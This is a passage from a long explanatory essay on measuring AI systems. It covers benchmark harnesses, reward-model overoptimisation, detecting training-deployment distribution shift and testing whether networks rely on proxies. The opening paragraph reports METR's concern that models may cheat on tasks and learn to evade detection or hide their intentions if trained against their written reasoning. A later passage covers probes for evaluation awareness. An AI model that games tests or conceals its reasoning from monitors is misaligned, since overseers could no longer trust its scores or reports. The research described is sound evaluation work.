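The rate of detected cheating is a proxy for how often a model misbehaves. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models show far fewer faults, because those models may have learned to evade detection. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI did not train against the model's written reasoning, since penalising what appears there could teach a model to hide its intentions.

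A score can mislead even without cheating, because it measures a model together with its harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another that preserved more of the model's earlier reasoning.

The scale can also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Lengthening a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes can therefore take much less improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

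### Later measurements and real work

METR's tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check, unlike much real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

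In a report on Anthropic's internal data that month, METR similarly warned that the index it used to estimate progress may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports figures from the company's own work. Agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code, so a single number for "ability" hides large differences between tasks.

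Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the real tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent success are about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap exists because METR measures task length using contractors who are new to each task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. His OpenAI figure also includes his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The exact multiples are uncertain, but his conclusion that benchmarks overstate practical ability is convincing, especially since METR itself finds that performance drops substantially when it judges work as a whole.

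### Would better graders and more data be enough?

One view is that these are ordinary measurement problems, which better reward models, more comparisons and more careful tests will solve. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this view. Larger proxy reward models and more data both led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more. The researchers also calculated that, if the coefficients in their formula stay constant, dividing the optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons, raises the final gold score by βd log k.

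The low exploit rates of some recent models also support this view. Developers can often close a loophole once they find it, and a hidden test suite is harder to exploit than a visible one.

Critics reply that a grader can improve on average and still make errors on the outputs that optimisation selects. In the example with rare large errors, halving the number of faulty answers would only make the collapse happen at a larger number of candidates. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* argues that a high score on standard tests of reward models does not guarantee less social bias.

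According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting a reward model for one bias redirects optimisation towards the biases that remain. A developer who removes the reward for length might then get answers with more flattery or more confident claims. The paper also describes graders that award points from a written checklist. In one, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to items that an answer should contain. Longer answers satisfied more of these items, so length became a proxy again without any human preference for it.

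Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people really want. If labellers reward agreement, developers will not correct that by collecting more comparisons, even in fresh rounds.

Better graders may still help, despite the critics' reply. In Gao and colleagues' formula, a smaller β makes the peak come later in optimisation, which may be enough if developers stop before it. To know where to stop, they need reference measurements of the optimised model's own answers, from people with enough time to check whether each answer is true or each program works. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that earlier research rarely examined how much optimisation a given set of comparisons can support. Until there is a reliable answer, developers have to repeat those measurements as training continues, even if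 they also change the preference training to make the model rely less on features such as length.

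## How can a mismatch between training and deployment inputs be detected?

Reference measurements are usually expensive, so designers should begin with checks that need only the inputs. In the simplest check, which requires no statistics, designers write down what each input means in the training data and in deployment, then look for differences.

| What to compare | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
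| Variable | Training catches include fish thrown back at sea, but new ones do not |
| Unit | Mileage is in miles in training and in kilometres in use |
| Instrument | A research team averages several blood-pressure readings, but a clinic takes one |
| Recording practice | A missing value is blank in training and zero in use |
| Time of availability | Training uses an offering's final subscription level, but an investor has only a partial figure |

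Dating every input, as an auditor would for the share-price networks, can detect the mismatch in the last row. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practice, Zinkevich recommends giving every group of inputs an owner and a written description of its source. Otherwise, when the person who created an input leaves, the team may no longer know what it means.

### One field, two quantities

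Training programs usually process stored records in large batches, while the program that serves predictions handles each request as it arrives. If engineers write separate code for the two, the same field name can refer to two different quantities. Suppose a car dealer's engine-wear network has an input called "mileage". The training program reads it from the last annual inspection, but the dealer's website uses today's odometer reading. If cars travel 8,000 miles a year, the inspection figure is on average about 4,000 miles too low. The network has learned how much wear goes with an outdated figure, so it overestimates the wear by about 4,000 miles' worth when given a current one. An engineer who read only one of the programs would find nothing wrong, because each definition is sensible on its own.

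Training-serving skew is a gap between a model's performance in training and in use. Zinkevich lists three causes: the training and serving programs handle data differently, the data change over time, or the model's outputs influence the data it later learns from. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), which collects studies of practitioners, reports that this skew is common and that many teams lack support for detecting it.

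In an engineering guide on the bank Nubank's website, Almeida describes a direct check for differences between the training code and the live code. Engineers record the inputs behind every live prediction, run the training program for the same dates and compare its inputs with the recorded ones. If the two programs give different mileages for the same car on the same day, engineers know without a statistical test that either the code or the definition is wrong. Zinkevich goes further and advises teams to train on the recorded live inputs. The quality of YouTube's home page improved significantly after its team did this.

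Comparing training inputs with deployment inputs does not reveal errors that both share. If the training and deployment programs read the same outdated table, their values agree. Google's app store, Play, once had a table that nobody had updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2 per cent. Systems that retrain themselves on recent data have a similar weakness. According to *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), the held-out cases are likely to contain the same corruption as the training cases, so a badly retrained model can pass validation and then do much worse in use.

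### Testing one input at a time

Once the definitions agree, designers can compare the values statistically. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared three common approaches, of which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the simplest. For each input, let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_train(x) − F_deploy(x)|.

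With n training cases and m deployment cases, D exceeds the following threshold by chance with a probability of about α:

√(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

For 200 cases on each side and an α of 5 per cent, the threshold is 1.36 × 0.1, or 0.136. Suppose 60 per cent of the training cars have travelled less than 50,000 miles, compared with 44 per cent of the dealer's cars, and the gap is no larger at any other mileage. D is then 0.16, which exceeds the threshold and triggers an alarm.

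A network with 20 inputs needs 20 tests. If the inputs are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5 to 0.25 per cent and raises the threshold to 0.183. The mileage gap of 0.16 no longer triggers an alarm. The correction reduces false alarms but also misses some real shifts.

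Larger samples lower the threshold. After the correction, it is 0.058 with 2,000 cases on each side and 0.006 with 200,000. Few designers would care about a gap that small, so a company with a lot of data should also decide how large a gap has to be before it matters. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which 200 readings from the same ten taxis are not, so they contain far less information than readings from 200 different cars.

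### Testing all the inputs together

A shift can change how inputs relate to each other without changing the distribution of any one input. Suppose older cars had the highest mileages in the training data, but nearly new cars have the highest mileages at the dealer. The overall distributions of age and mileage could be the same as before, so testing each input separately would find nothing. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Shift Localization Network*, call this a correlation shift.

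Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect it because it compares whole cases. It starts from a similarity score, such as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two cases and σ sets the scale. The score is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. Designers then calculate

MMD² = average k within the training cases + average k within the deployment cases − 2 × average k between the two groups.

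If the average similarity between cases is 0.50 within one group, 0.52 within the other and 0.45 across the two, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.12. To test whether this is more than chance would produce, a program pools all the cases, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. It reports a mismatch if the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

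The inputs need comparable scales, or differences of thousands of miles will outweigh differences of a few years. The calculation is also slow for large groups, because two groups of 10,000 cases contain about 200 million pairs, so Rabanser and colleagues used it on no more than 1,000 deployment cases.

Another way to compare whole cases is to train a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases. Designers take equal numbers of each, train the classifier on half of them and test it on the rest. If the distributions are the same, it should be right about half the time, and with 200 test cases it would get 113 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time. In the work of Zech and colleagues, the network that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from was in effect a very successful classifier of this kind. Designers can also look at the cases the classifier most confidently assigns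 to deployment, which often reveal what has changed.

### How often the tests detect a shift

Rabanser and colleagues tried the tests on two collections of small images that they had altered, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
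|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier for training against deployment | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The method in the second row is convenient because designers can use the image classifier they already have. The classifier turns thousands of pixel values into ten class probabilities, so the 5 per cent significance level is divided among far fewer tests. But different images can produce the same ten probabilities, so the tests will miss a shift that changes the images without changing those probabilities.

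Detection also depended heavily on the kind of shift. With 10,000 images, the output test detected every large rotation or displacement, but only 10 per cent of the cases of faint noise. A clinic with 100 new patients can therefore conclude little from a test that detects no shift, since it may have had too few cases to detect one.

### Finding the input that shifted

A single test on all the inputs together does not show which one to investigate. Barrabés and colleagues define the shifted inputs as the smallest set whose removal makes the remaining inputs follow the same distribution in both datasets. An earlier method, DataFix, searches for this set by training a group of decision trees to tell the datasets apart and removing the inputs the trees use most. It repeats these steps until the difference between the datasets is as small as possible.

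Their own method replaces the search with a neural network trained beforehand on many datasets with simulated shifts. The network receives summaries of the two collections, such as averages and histograms, and estimates the probability that each input has shifted. Designers can use it on new data without retraining, and the researchers report that it is faster and more accurate than earlier methods.

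The method assumes that only some of the inputs have shifted. More than one answer can also fit the definition. In the example of nearly new cars with high mileages, removing either age or mileage makes the rest match, so a program has no basis for choosing which of the two has shifted.

Monitoring the right input can reveal a mismatch, but it does not identify the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. A fall in recorded listening may mean that people are listening less, or that a program has failed to match users with their listening records and has filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded values can look alike, but the service might need to retrain the model in the first case and repair the program in the second. The service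 could tell the two cases apart by logging whether each match succeeded.

### Alarms for harmless shifts

Many real shifts do not reduce a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and used it on photographs taken from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a shift between the training and test parts of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had assumed was split at random. The sixes in the training part lean slightly further to the right, which also made no difference to accuracy.

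The size of a shift does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues cite earlier work in which measures of input shift correlated only weakly with loss of performance. In one week of their own simulation of the streaming service, the program failed to match a substantial share of users with their profiles, but fixing this would have helped little. A change in how the service coded payment methods did the most harm that week. A shift in an input that the network ignores does no harm, but only tests of the network can show which inputs it ignores.

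Designers can estimate the harm before new outcomes are known by reusing old cases with known outcomes. Suppose the engine-wear network has an average error of 0.2 on family cars and 0.6 on taxis. On a collection of 80 per cent family cars and 20 per cent taxis, the average error is 0.28. A dealer with the opposite mix should expect 0.52. This method, called importance weighting, gives old cases more weight if similar cases are more common in deployment than in the old collection. It assumes that cases with the same inputs still have the same outcomes.

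Leest and colleagues tested the assumption on the streaming data. When they simulated a real fall in listening, weighting estimated the model's F1 score with an average error of 0.01. When they instead set the listening records of half the users to zero, the error was 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. The method had given more weight to old cases of truly inactive users, but the users with false zeros were still listening and were less likely to leave.

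Their remedy is to introduce the same fault into the old data, apply the weights and then score the model. In tests with missing values on the same data, the average error in the F1 score was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for weighting alone. The researchers created the faults themselves and assumed in these tests that engineers had identified them correctly, so the improvement could be smaller in a real system.

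Another approach uses disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a network whose last layer represents a range of plausible classifiers instead of one. For each batch of cases, they draw many sets of predictions from that range and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's usual answers. They first do this for many held-out batches. A new batch then triggers an alarm if its disagreement rate is higher than in, say, 90 per cent of the held-out batches.

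The table compares this method, D3M, with others on three shifts that were known to reduce accuracy. Each test had 50 new cases.

| Method | Heart disease at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier for training against deployment | 98% | 4% | 59% |
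| MMD with a learned similarity score | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The two methods based on disagreement were much better at detecting the subtle change in the photographs. D3M did slightly worse than Detectron on two of the three datasets, but it does not need the original training data once the network is in use, which matters if those data are confidential patient records. It also raised few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, when the inputs changed but accuracy hardly fell. However, its results were erratic, and its detection rate on the heart-disease data had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

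*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a related method by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to estimate the first model's errors. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that methods that don't use true labels can limit false alarms only under assumptions that are hard to validate. The objection also applies to D3M, whose guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift.

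### Silence when the relationship changes

A relationship shift can occur while the inputs look the same, as with the hybrids on the dealer's lot and the fishing quota. None of the newer checks can detect such a shift, because the network's outputs, the disagreement rates and the estimated errors are all calculated from the inputs. If the distribution of the inputs hasn't changed, neither has the distribution of anything calculated from them.

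The exam example shows how large the hidden error can be. Suppose the applicants' average understanding falls by 0.5, while coaching in exam technique raises every mark by 0.5. The marks then have exactly the same distribution as before, so even a test on a million marks would detect no change. But every prediction is 0.5 higher than it should be, and the mean squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.45.

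Something similar may have happened in the streaming data. In the eighth week of the simulation, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate that Leest and colleagues had built from old cases missed it. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week. The researchers did not establish the cause of the fall, which also appeared in the data without the faults they had added. A real service would have learned of the problem 37 days late, because outcomes took that long to arrive.

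### How many reference measurements are enough?

To detect such a change, designers have to measure the target quantity in some of the new cases and compare it with the network's predictions. If the errors have standard deviation σ and the smallest average error that matters is δ, the number of measurements needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting an average error of size δ. In the exam example, the errors have a variance of 0.20 and so a standard deviation of about 0.45. To detect an average error of 0.2, the college needs (2.8 × 0.45/0.2)², or about 40 oral examinations. An average error of 0.1 would take about 160, because halving δ quadruples the number. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the average errors of coached and uncoached applicants would take about 80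 examinations in each group.

The college should also check how widely the errors scatter, because a switch to the shorter exam would leave the average error at zero but raise the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.68. Forty measurements are enough to detect this, since without a switch the mean squared error would exceed 0.28 less than 5 per cent of the time.

These must be measurements of the target. Comparing the predictions with 40 new exam marks would show only whether the network still predicts marks.

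Checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A college that ran a separate 5 per cent test every month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Zhang and colleagues use wider margins that limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks.

Evaluators can combine a small number of true labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a language model judges another model's answers and marks 10 per cent of 1,000 answers wrong. People check a separate random sample of 100 answers and find 20 per cent wrong, while the judge marks only 12 per cent of that sample wrong. The judge therefore underestimates the model's error rate by 8 percentage points, and adding these to the original 10 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 18 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a good judge makes it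 more precise.

In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the researchers provided one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The model's average error since the start passed the permitted limit at step 600. A method that combined true labels with cheap ones raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. When a language model faced harder questions, its error passed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530 respectively. Adding cheap labels therefore shortened the delay by about a fifth for the images and an eighth for the questions, but true labels were still needed. These tests allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have lengthened the delays.

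### Where to measure

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires a random sample of deployment cases, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average error. But a random sample can be slow to reveal a fault in a small group. Suppose a tenth of a dealer's cars are hybrids and the network overestimates their engine wear by 0.5, while its other errors average zero, so the average error over all cars is only 0.05. With errors as scattered as in the exam example, a mechanic would have to open about 700 randomly chosen engines to detect that average error, while about ten hybrid engines would be enough to detect the overestimate of 0.5.

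The dealer can't target hybrids without first suspecting them, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on a random sample and part on groups in which the relationship could have changed. New rules, new equipment and new kinds of customer are all reasons to suspect a change. To combine the two parts into an overall average, the dealer weights each car by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a car with a 30 per cent chance gets a weight of 10/3.

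Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as deployment inputs. If the network does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the cases in the sample. The method suits an input shift, but it doesn't help detect a relationship shift in cases that resemble the training data. It may also overstate the average error because it tests the network on the most unusual cases.

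Sometimes the network's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. If a spam filter blocks a message, the recipient can't report that it was genuine. Zinkevich's solution is to deliver a random 1 per cent of all messages regardless of what the filter predicts. A filter that blocked 75 per cent of spam would still block at least 74 per cent, and the delivered 1 per cent would be an unbiased sample of all messages. A hospital could fully examine a random sample of patients whom its network had rated as low risk, though it could not withhold treatment at random.

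### When the target is known only years later

When a target takes years to observe, a more expensive measurement is sometimes available sooner. A mechanic, for example, can open an engine today instead of waiting for it to fail. Where this is impossible, designers can at least use past cases to see how quickly similar networks became inaccurate. Zinkevich advises testing a model on data from after its training period, as in the rolling test of first-day returns. When the target is delayed, the gap between training and test data should include the whole delay. If a newly listed company's value takes five years to emerge, designers who train on listings from before 2015 should test on listings from 2020 instead of 2015, because 2020 is the first year they could have used the network.

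Designers can provisionally check predictions against an earlier outcome, such as a company's first-year profit. This outcome is also a proxy, so they should first compare it with the final outcome for older companies, though that relationship may change too. They should also store every prediction with its date, its inputs and the version of the network that made it, so that they can score it once the final outcome is known. Until then, nobody can rule out a relationship shift, which is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions that would be hard to reverse.

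### The checks in order

1. Compare the variable, unit, instrument, recording practice and time of availability of each input in training and in use.
2. Run the training code on a sample of live cases and investigate every value that differs.
3. Test each input separately, then test all of them together.
4. If there is a shift, find the inputs responsible and establish whether the cases or the recording changed.
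5. Estimate the harm from old cases with known outcomes.
6. Measure the target quantity in a random sample of new cases and in any suspect groups, even if no earlier check has raised an alarm.
7. Repeat the measurements on a schedule, and after any change in rules, equipment or users.

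## How can one tell whether a trained network relies on a proxy?

A change in the markings on X-rays harms a diagnostic network only if the network uses them. Designers can check whether it does by altering the markings and observing the output, or by examining the network's internal calculations. They should usually try altering the markings first, because a network relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the output, and this method tests that directly.

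### Changing the proxy while the target stays the same

In a counterfactual test, designers copy a case, change only the proxy and run both versions through the network. The average difference between the two outputs across many cases measures how much the network relies on the proxy. If a network becomes much less confident that an image shows a cow when a neutral background replaces the grass, it relies on the grass.

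The edit must leave the target quantity unchanged and add nothing else that could affect the output. For example, pasting a cow onto a new background may leave an odd outline. Edits of the same size elsewhere in the image are a useful control, so DeGrave and colleagues compared their swap of X-ray markers with 1,000 random swaps.

For some problems, mathematics guarantees that the target stays the same when a researcher changes a possible proxy. Tanaka and colleagues used such a guarantee in their experiment on search algorithms and call the procedure the Rubber Ruler Test. A search algorithm looks for the lowest point of a landscape by measuring the height at one place after another. Suppose three places have heights of 0, 0.1 and 1, and a researcher stretches the scale so that these become 0, 0.9 and 1. An algorithm that uses only the order of the heights will make the same choices. But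 the average height has risen from 0.37 to 0.63, so a model that uses the average as a proxy may change its prediction.

The test has four steps:

1. Train the model on the original problems, of which there were 2,400 in the experiment.
2. Stretch the heights in each of the 240 test problems with a random curve that always rises.
3. Run the search algorithms again to find out how they perform on the stretched problems.
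4. Recalculate the features and score the model's predictions.

The algorithms' relative performance was identical on all 240 problems, but the stretching changed 23 of the model's 59 features. Because the full model relied on those 23, its R², the share of the variation in the outcome that it accounts for, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. This was below the 0.45 of the model restricted to the 36 unchanged features. With four more sets of random curves, the full model's R² was between −0.04 and 0.13, where a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

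This is strong evidence that the full model relied on shortcuts. The evidence that the restricted model would usually do better on stretched problems is weaker. All the problems came from 24 mathematical functions, and the comparison between the two models became inconclusive when the researchers allowed for a different choice of functions. They also tested only one pair of algorithms that use order alone. If an algorithm uses the heights themselves, stretching can change the right answer, so a lower score might only mean that the model failed to follow that change.

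Designers in other fields can look for similar guarantees. For example, a network that estimates a company's value should give the same answer before and after a share split.

Rewriting a sentence offers no such guarantee, so each edit needs a check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both the edits and the checks for classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appeared. A language model proposed many such patterns, each as a short program that detects the pattern in a sentence. The researchers kept the patterns whose link with a label also held in a separate part of the data. A language model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern, the short program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model checked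 that the correct label had not changed.

The edits confirmed that a language network called BERT relied on nine of ten patterns. They confirmed only six for RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same sentences. A separate test on classifiers of positive and negative opinions confirmed reliance on none of the patterns. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a network, but it does not show what that network has learned. The method may also identify the wrong pattern, because when an example contained several, the language model normally removed them together, and any of them could have changed the output.

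### Making the proxy and the target disagree

A conflict test uses cases in which the proxy indicates one answer and the target another. For example, the crossed-cue test in *When Listening Becomes Easier* gives a robot the instruction for one task and the visual cue for another. In the simulated version, the cue was the camera angle, and the shortcut rate was the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that matched the angle.

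The table gives averages over three training runs in a simulator. Each run had 40 trials for each of the four combinations of task and angle.

| Robot controller | Success with the usual pairing | Success with crossed pairing | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% | 4% | 17% |
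| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

SmolVLA failed nine crossed trials in ten, but it never went for the wrong object, so its failures had some other cause. A test that counted only successes, without recording what the robot attempted, would have made it look almost as dependent on the camera angle as π0. The averages also hide large differences between training runs. The 17 per cent for SmolVLA-VLM has a standard deviation of 28 points, so it probably came almost entirely from one run.

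On a real robot, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour of a cup in 7 of 40 crossed trials when only the colour had matched the task in training. When the background had matched too, it followed the cues in all 40. A designer who tests only a weak cue may therefore miss a strong dependence on several cues together.

Sometimes the held-out data already contain examples in which the proxy conflicts with the correct answer. Suppose that the background suggests the right animal in 900 of 1,000 photographs, and a network classifies 950 correctly. If its 50 errors have nothing to do with the background, about 5 of them should be among the 100 photographs with misleading backgrounds. If all 50 are among those 100, the network is right every time the background suggests the right animal and only half the time when it doesn't. Ravuru and Srivastava use a similar comparison as a quick screen before making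 any edits. It cannot replace the edits, because photographs with unusual backgrounds may be harder to classify for other reasons; cows on a beach, for example, might be further from the camera.

Designers can also train a model on the proxy alone. In the pneumonia study, for example, a rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate did well on the combined test images. A high score means that a network could do well by using the proxy, but the network may have learned something else. The network may also rely on the proxy even if the score is low, since a proxy that is useless alone can be informative in combination with another input.

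### Which parts of an input affect the output?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when one input is changed slightly. Reber and colleagues used it on their share-price networks to find whether a higher value of each input raised or lowered the predicted mispricing. For an image, a program can calculate the slope of the output with respect to every pixel and display the results as a map. This is the simplest form of input attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributes to the output.

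A slope describes only small changes, so it can mislead when the network is already confident. In the earlier two-weight network, grass contributed 2.7 to a cow's margin of 3, and the probability of a cow was 95 per cent. The curve is so flat there that its slope predicts a fall of 12 percentage points if the grass disappears. The actual fall is 38 points, to 57 per cent.

The integrated gradients method reduces this problem by averaging the slopes over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one. The contributions add up to the whole change in output. Here the probability rises from 50 to 95 per cent, and the method attributes 41 of those 45 percentage points to grass.

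An attribution map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network has detected there. If the map highlights the lungs in an X-ray, the network may be responding to signs of disease or to the sharpness of the machine's images. Each map also covers only one case, and nobody can inspect thousands of them carefully.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups similar attribution maps across a dataset to reveal strategies that the network uses repeatedly. In a collection of X-rays, the maps in one group might highlight the lungs, and those in another the corner where technicians place a marker. A person then needs to examine only a few groups and may notice a shortcut that nobody had thought to test. However, the groups are only as reliable as the maps, and a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as its contrast, may not form a recognisable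 group.

### Probes and concept directions

The values that a network calculates between its input and its output are its activations. A list of n activations is a point in a space with n dimensions, and researchers often assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in this space. To find the direction for "horse", they collect the activations for images with and without horses and train a probe to separate them. A linear probe predicts a horse when

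v · z + b > 0,

where z is the list of activations, b is a constant and v is the concept direction.

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then uses the direction v to measure a concept's influence. It calculates the proportion of images in a class for which moving the activations slightly along v would raise the network's score for that class. Unlike a map, TCAV can test a concept such as "striped" that has no fixed place in the image. But someone has to choose the concept and collect examples of it.

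The probe can also learn a proxy for the concept it is meant to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with 148 concepts in ResNet-50, a standard image network. For each concept they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe, using as its positive examples images without the concept that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it. The second "horse" probe was therefore trained without any images of horses. On new images, the ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second probes 74 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

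A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has found the concept. The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is to be expected, because the ordinary probe's mistakes determined which images the second probe learned from. A probe may also mistake a cow for a horse because of the cow's legs and coat rather than the field behind it.

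Language models have the same problem. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model's activations represent a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary prompts in the format of a benchmark, such as multiple choice, and a standard probe classified 94.5 per cent of them as tests. Training the probe on examples in which format and purpose varied separately reduced that figure to 7.2 per cent. The same precaution would help with images, such as including empty fields among the examples without horses.

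### Encoding and reliance

Even a probe that has found the right concept shows only that the network encodes it. Suppose a probe can predict from a diagnostic network's activations which hospital a scan came from. The network may encode the hospital without using it in the diagnosis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on networks' internal workings, notes that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output.

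To test for reliance, researchers remove or change the feature inside the network and let the rest of the calculation continue. If v is the hospital direction, scaled to length 1, they can replace the activations z with

z − (v · z)v,

which leaves nothing along v. If the diagnoses change, the network was using something along that direction. Researchers can also replace the hospital part of one scan's activations with the value from another hospital's scan, which keeps the activations closer to ones the network normally produces.

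This test can indicate that a network relies on the hospital when it does not. If the directions for the hospital and the disease have a cosine of 0.6, removing the hospital direction also removes 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the signal along the disease direction. A network that relied only on the disease would then change its diagnoses. Researchers should therefore check how much the edit has weakened other features. The test can also miss reliance on the hospital, because the network may also encode the hospital along another direction. For both reasons, it is best to confirm the result by changing the markings on the scan itself.

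The robot experiments show that a network can encode a proxy without relying on it. After the researchers trained π0 with a method designed to discourage use of the camera angle, its shortcut rate fell from 99 per cent to zero. Yet in models trained this way, probes could still consistently identify the task from the visual signals, so a designer who judged the training by the probes would have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

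The researchers also developed an internal measure of which task a controller is about to perform. They recorded the average activations for each of the two usual pairings, then calculated

m = (distance to the instructed task − distance to the cue's task)/distance between the two

for the activations in a crossed case. A positive value means that the activations are closer to those for the cue's task. Over 21 combinations of controller and camera angle, this measure ranked shortcut rates well, with a rank correlation of 0.83. It is therefore a cheap proxy for running the robot.

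To find where the dependence arose, they blocked image information from reaching the network's action-planning part, one layer at a time. Blocking it in the early layers moved the activations away from the cue's task. In later layers, information from the instruction moved the activations back towards the right task in SmolVLA, but in π0 this correction was weak or even reversed. These interventions are better evidence of cause than the probes, although they measured changes in activations, not in the robot's movements.

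### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concept that somebody trains it to detect. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations into separate features without any labels. It is a second network, which learns to approximate each list of activations as a sum,

z ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a direction and most of the amounts a are zero for any one input. Researchers give a direction a name by examining the inputs for which its amount is large. They can then set that amount to zero and see whether the output changes.

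In principle, a sparse autoencoder could reveal a "grass" feature in a cow detector before anyone suspected it. But tests of this method often start from a shortcut that the researchers already know. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares images with and without a known cue and selects the features whose average activation is higher by a set margin when the cue is present. It then sets those features to zero and measures the accuracy of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests a classifier that identifies people's professions from a language model's activations. It uses a probe for the known shortcut to choose which features to remove, then scores the classifier on balanced data. Both procedures can show that an autoencoder separates a known shortcut from the rest of the activations, but not that it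 would lead anyone to an unknown one.

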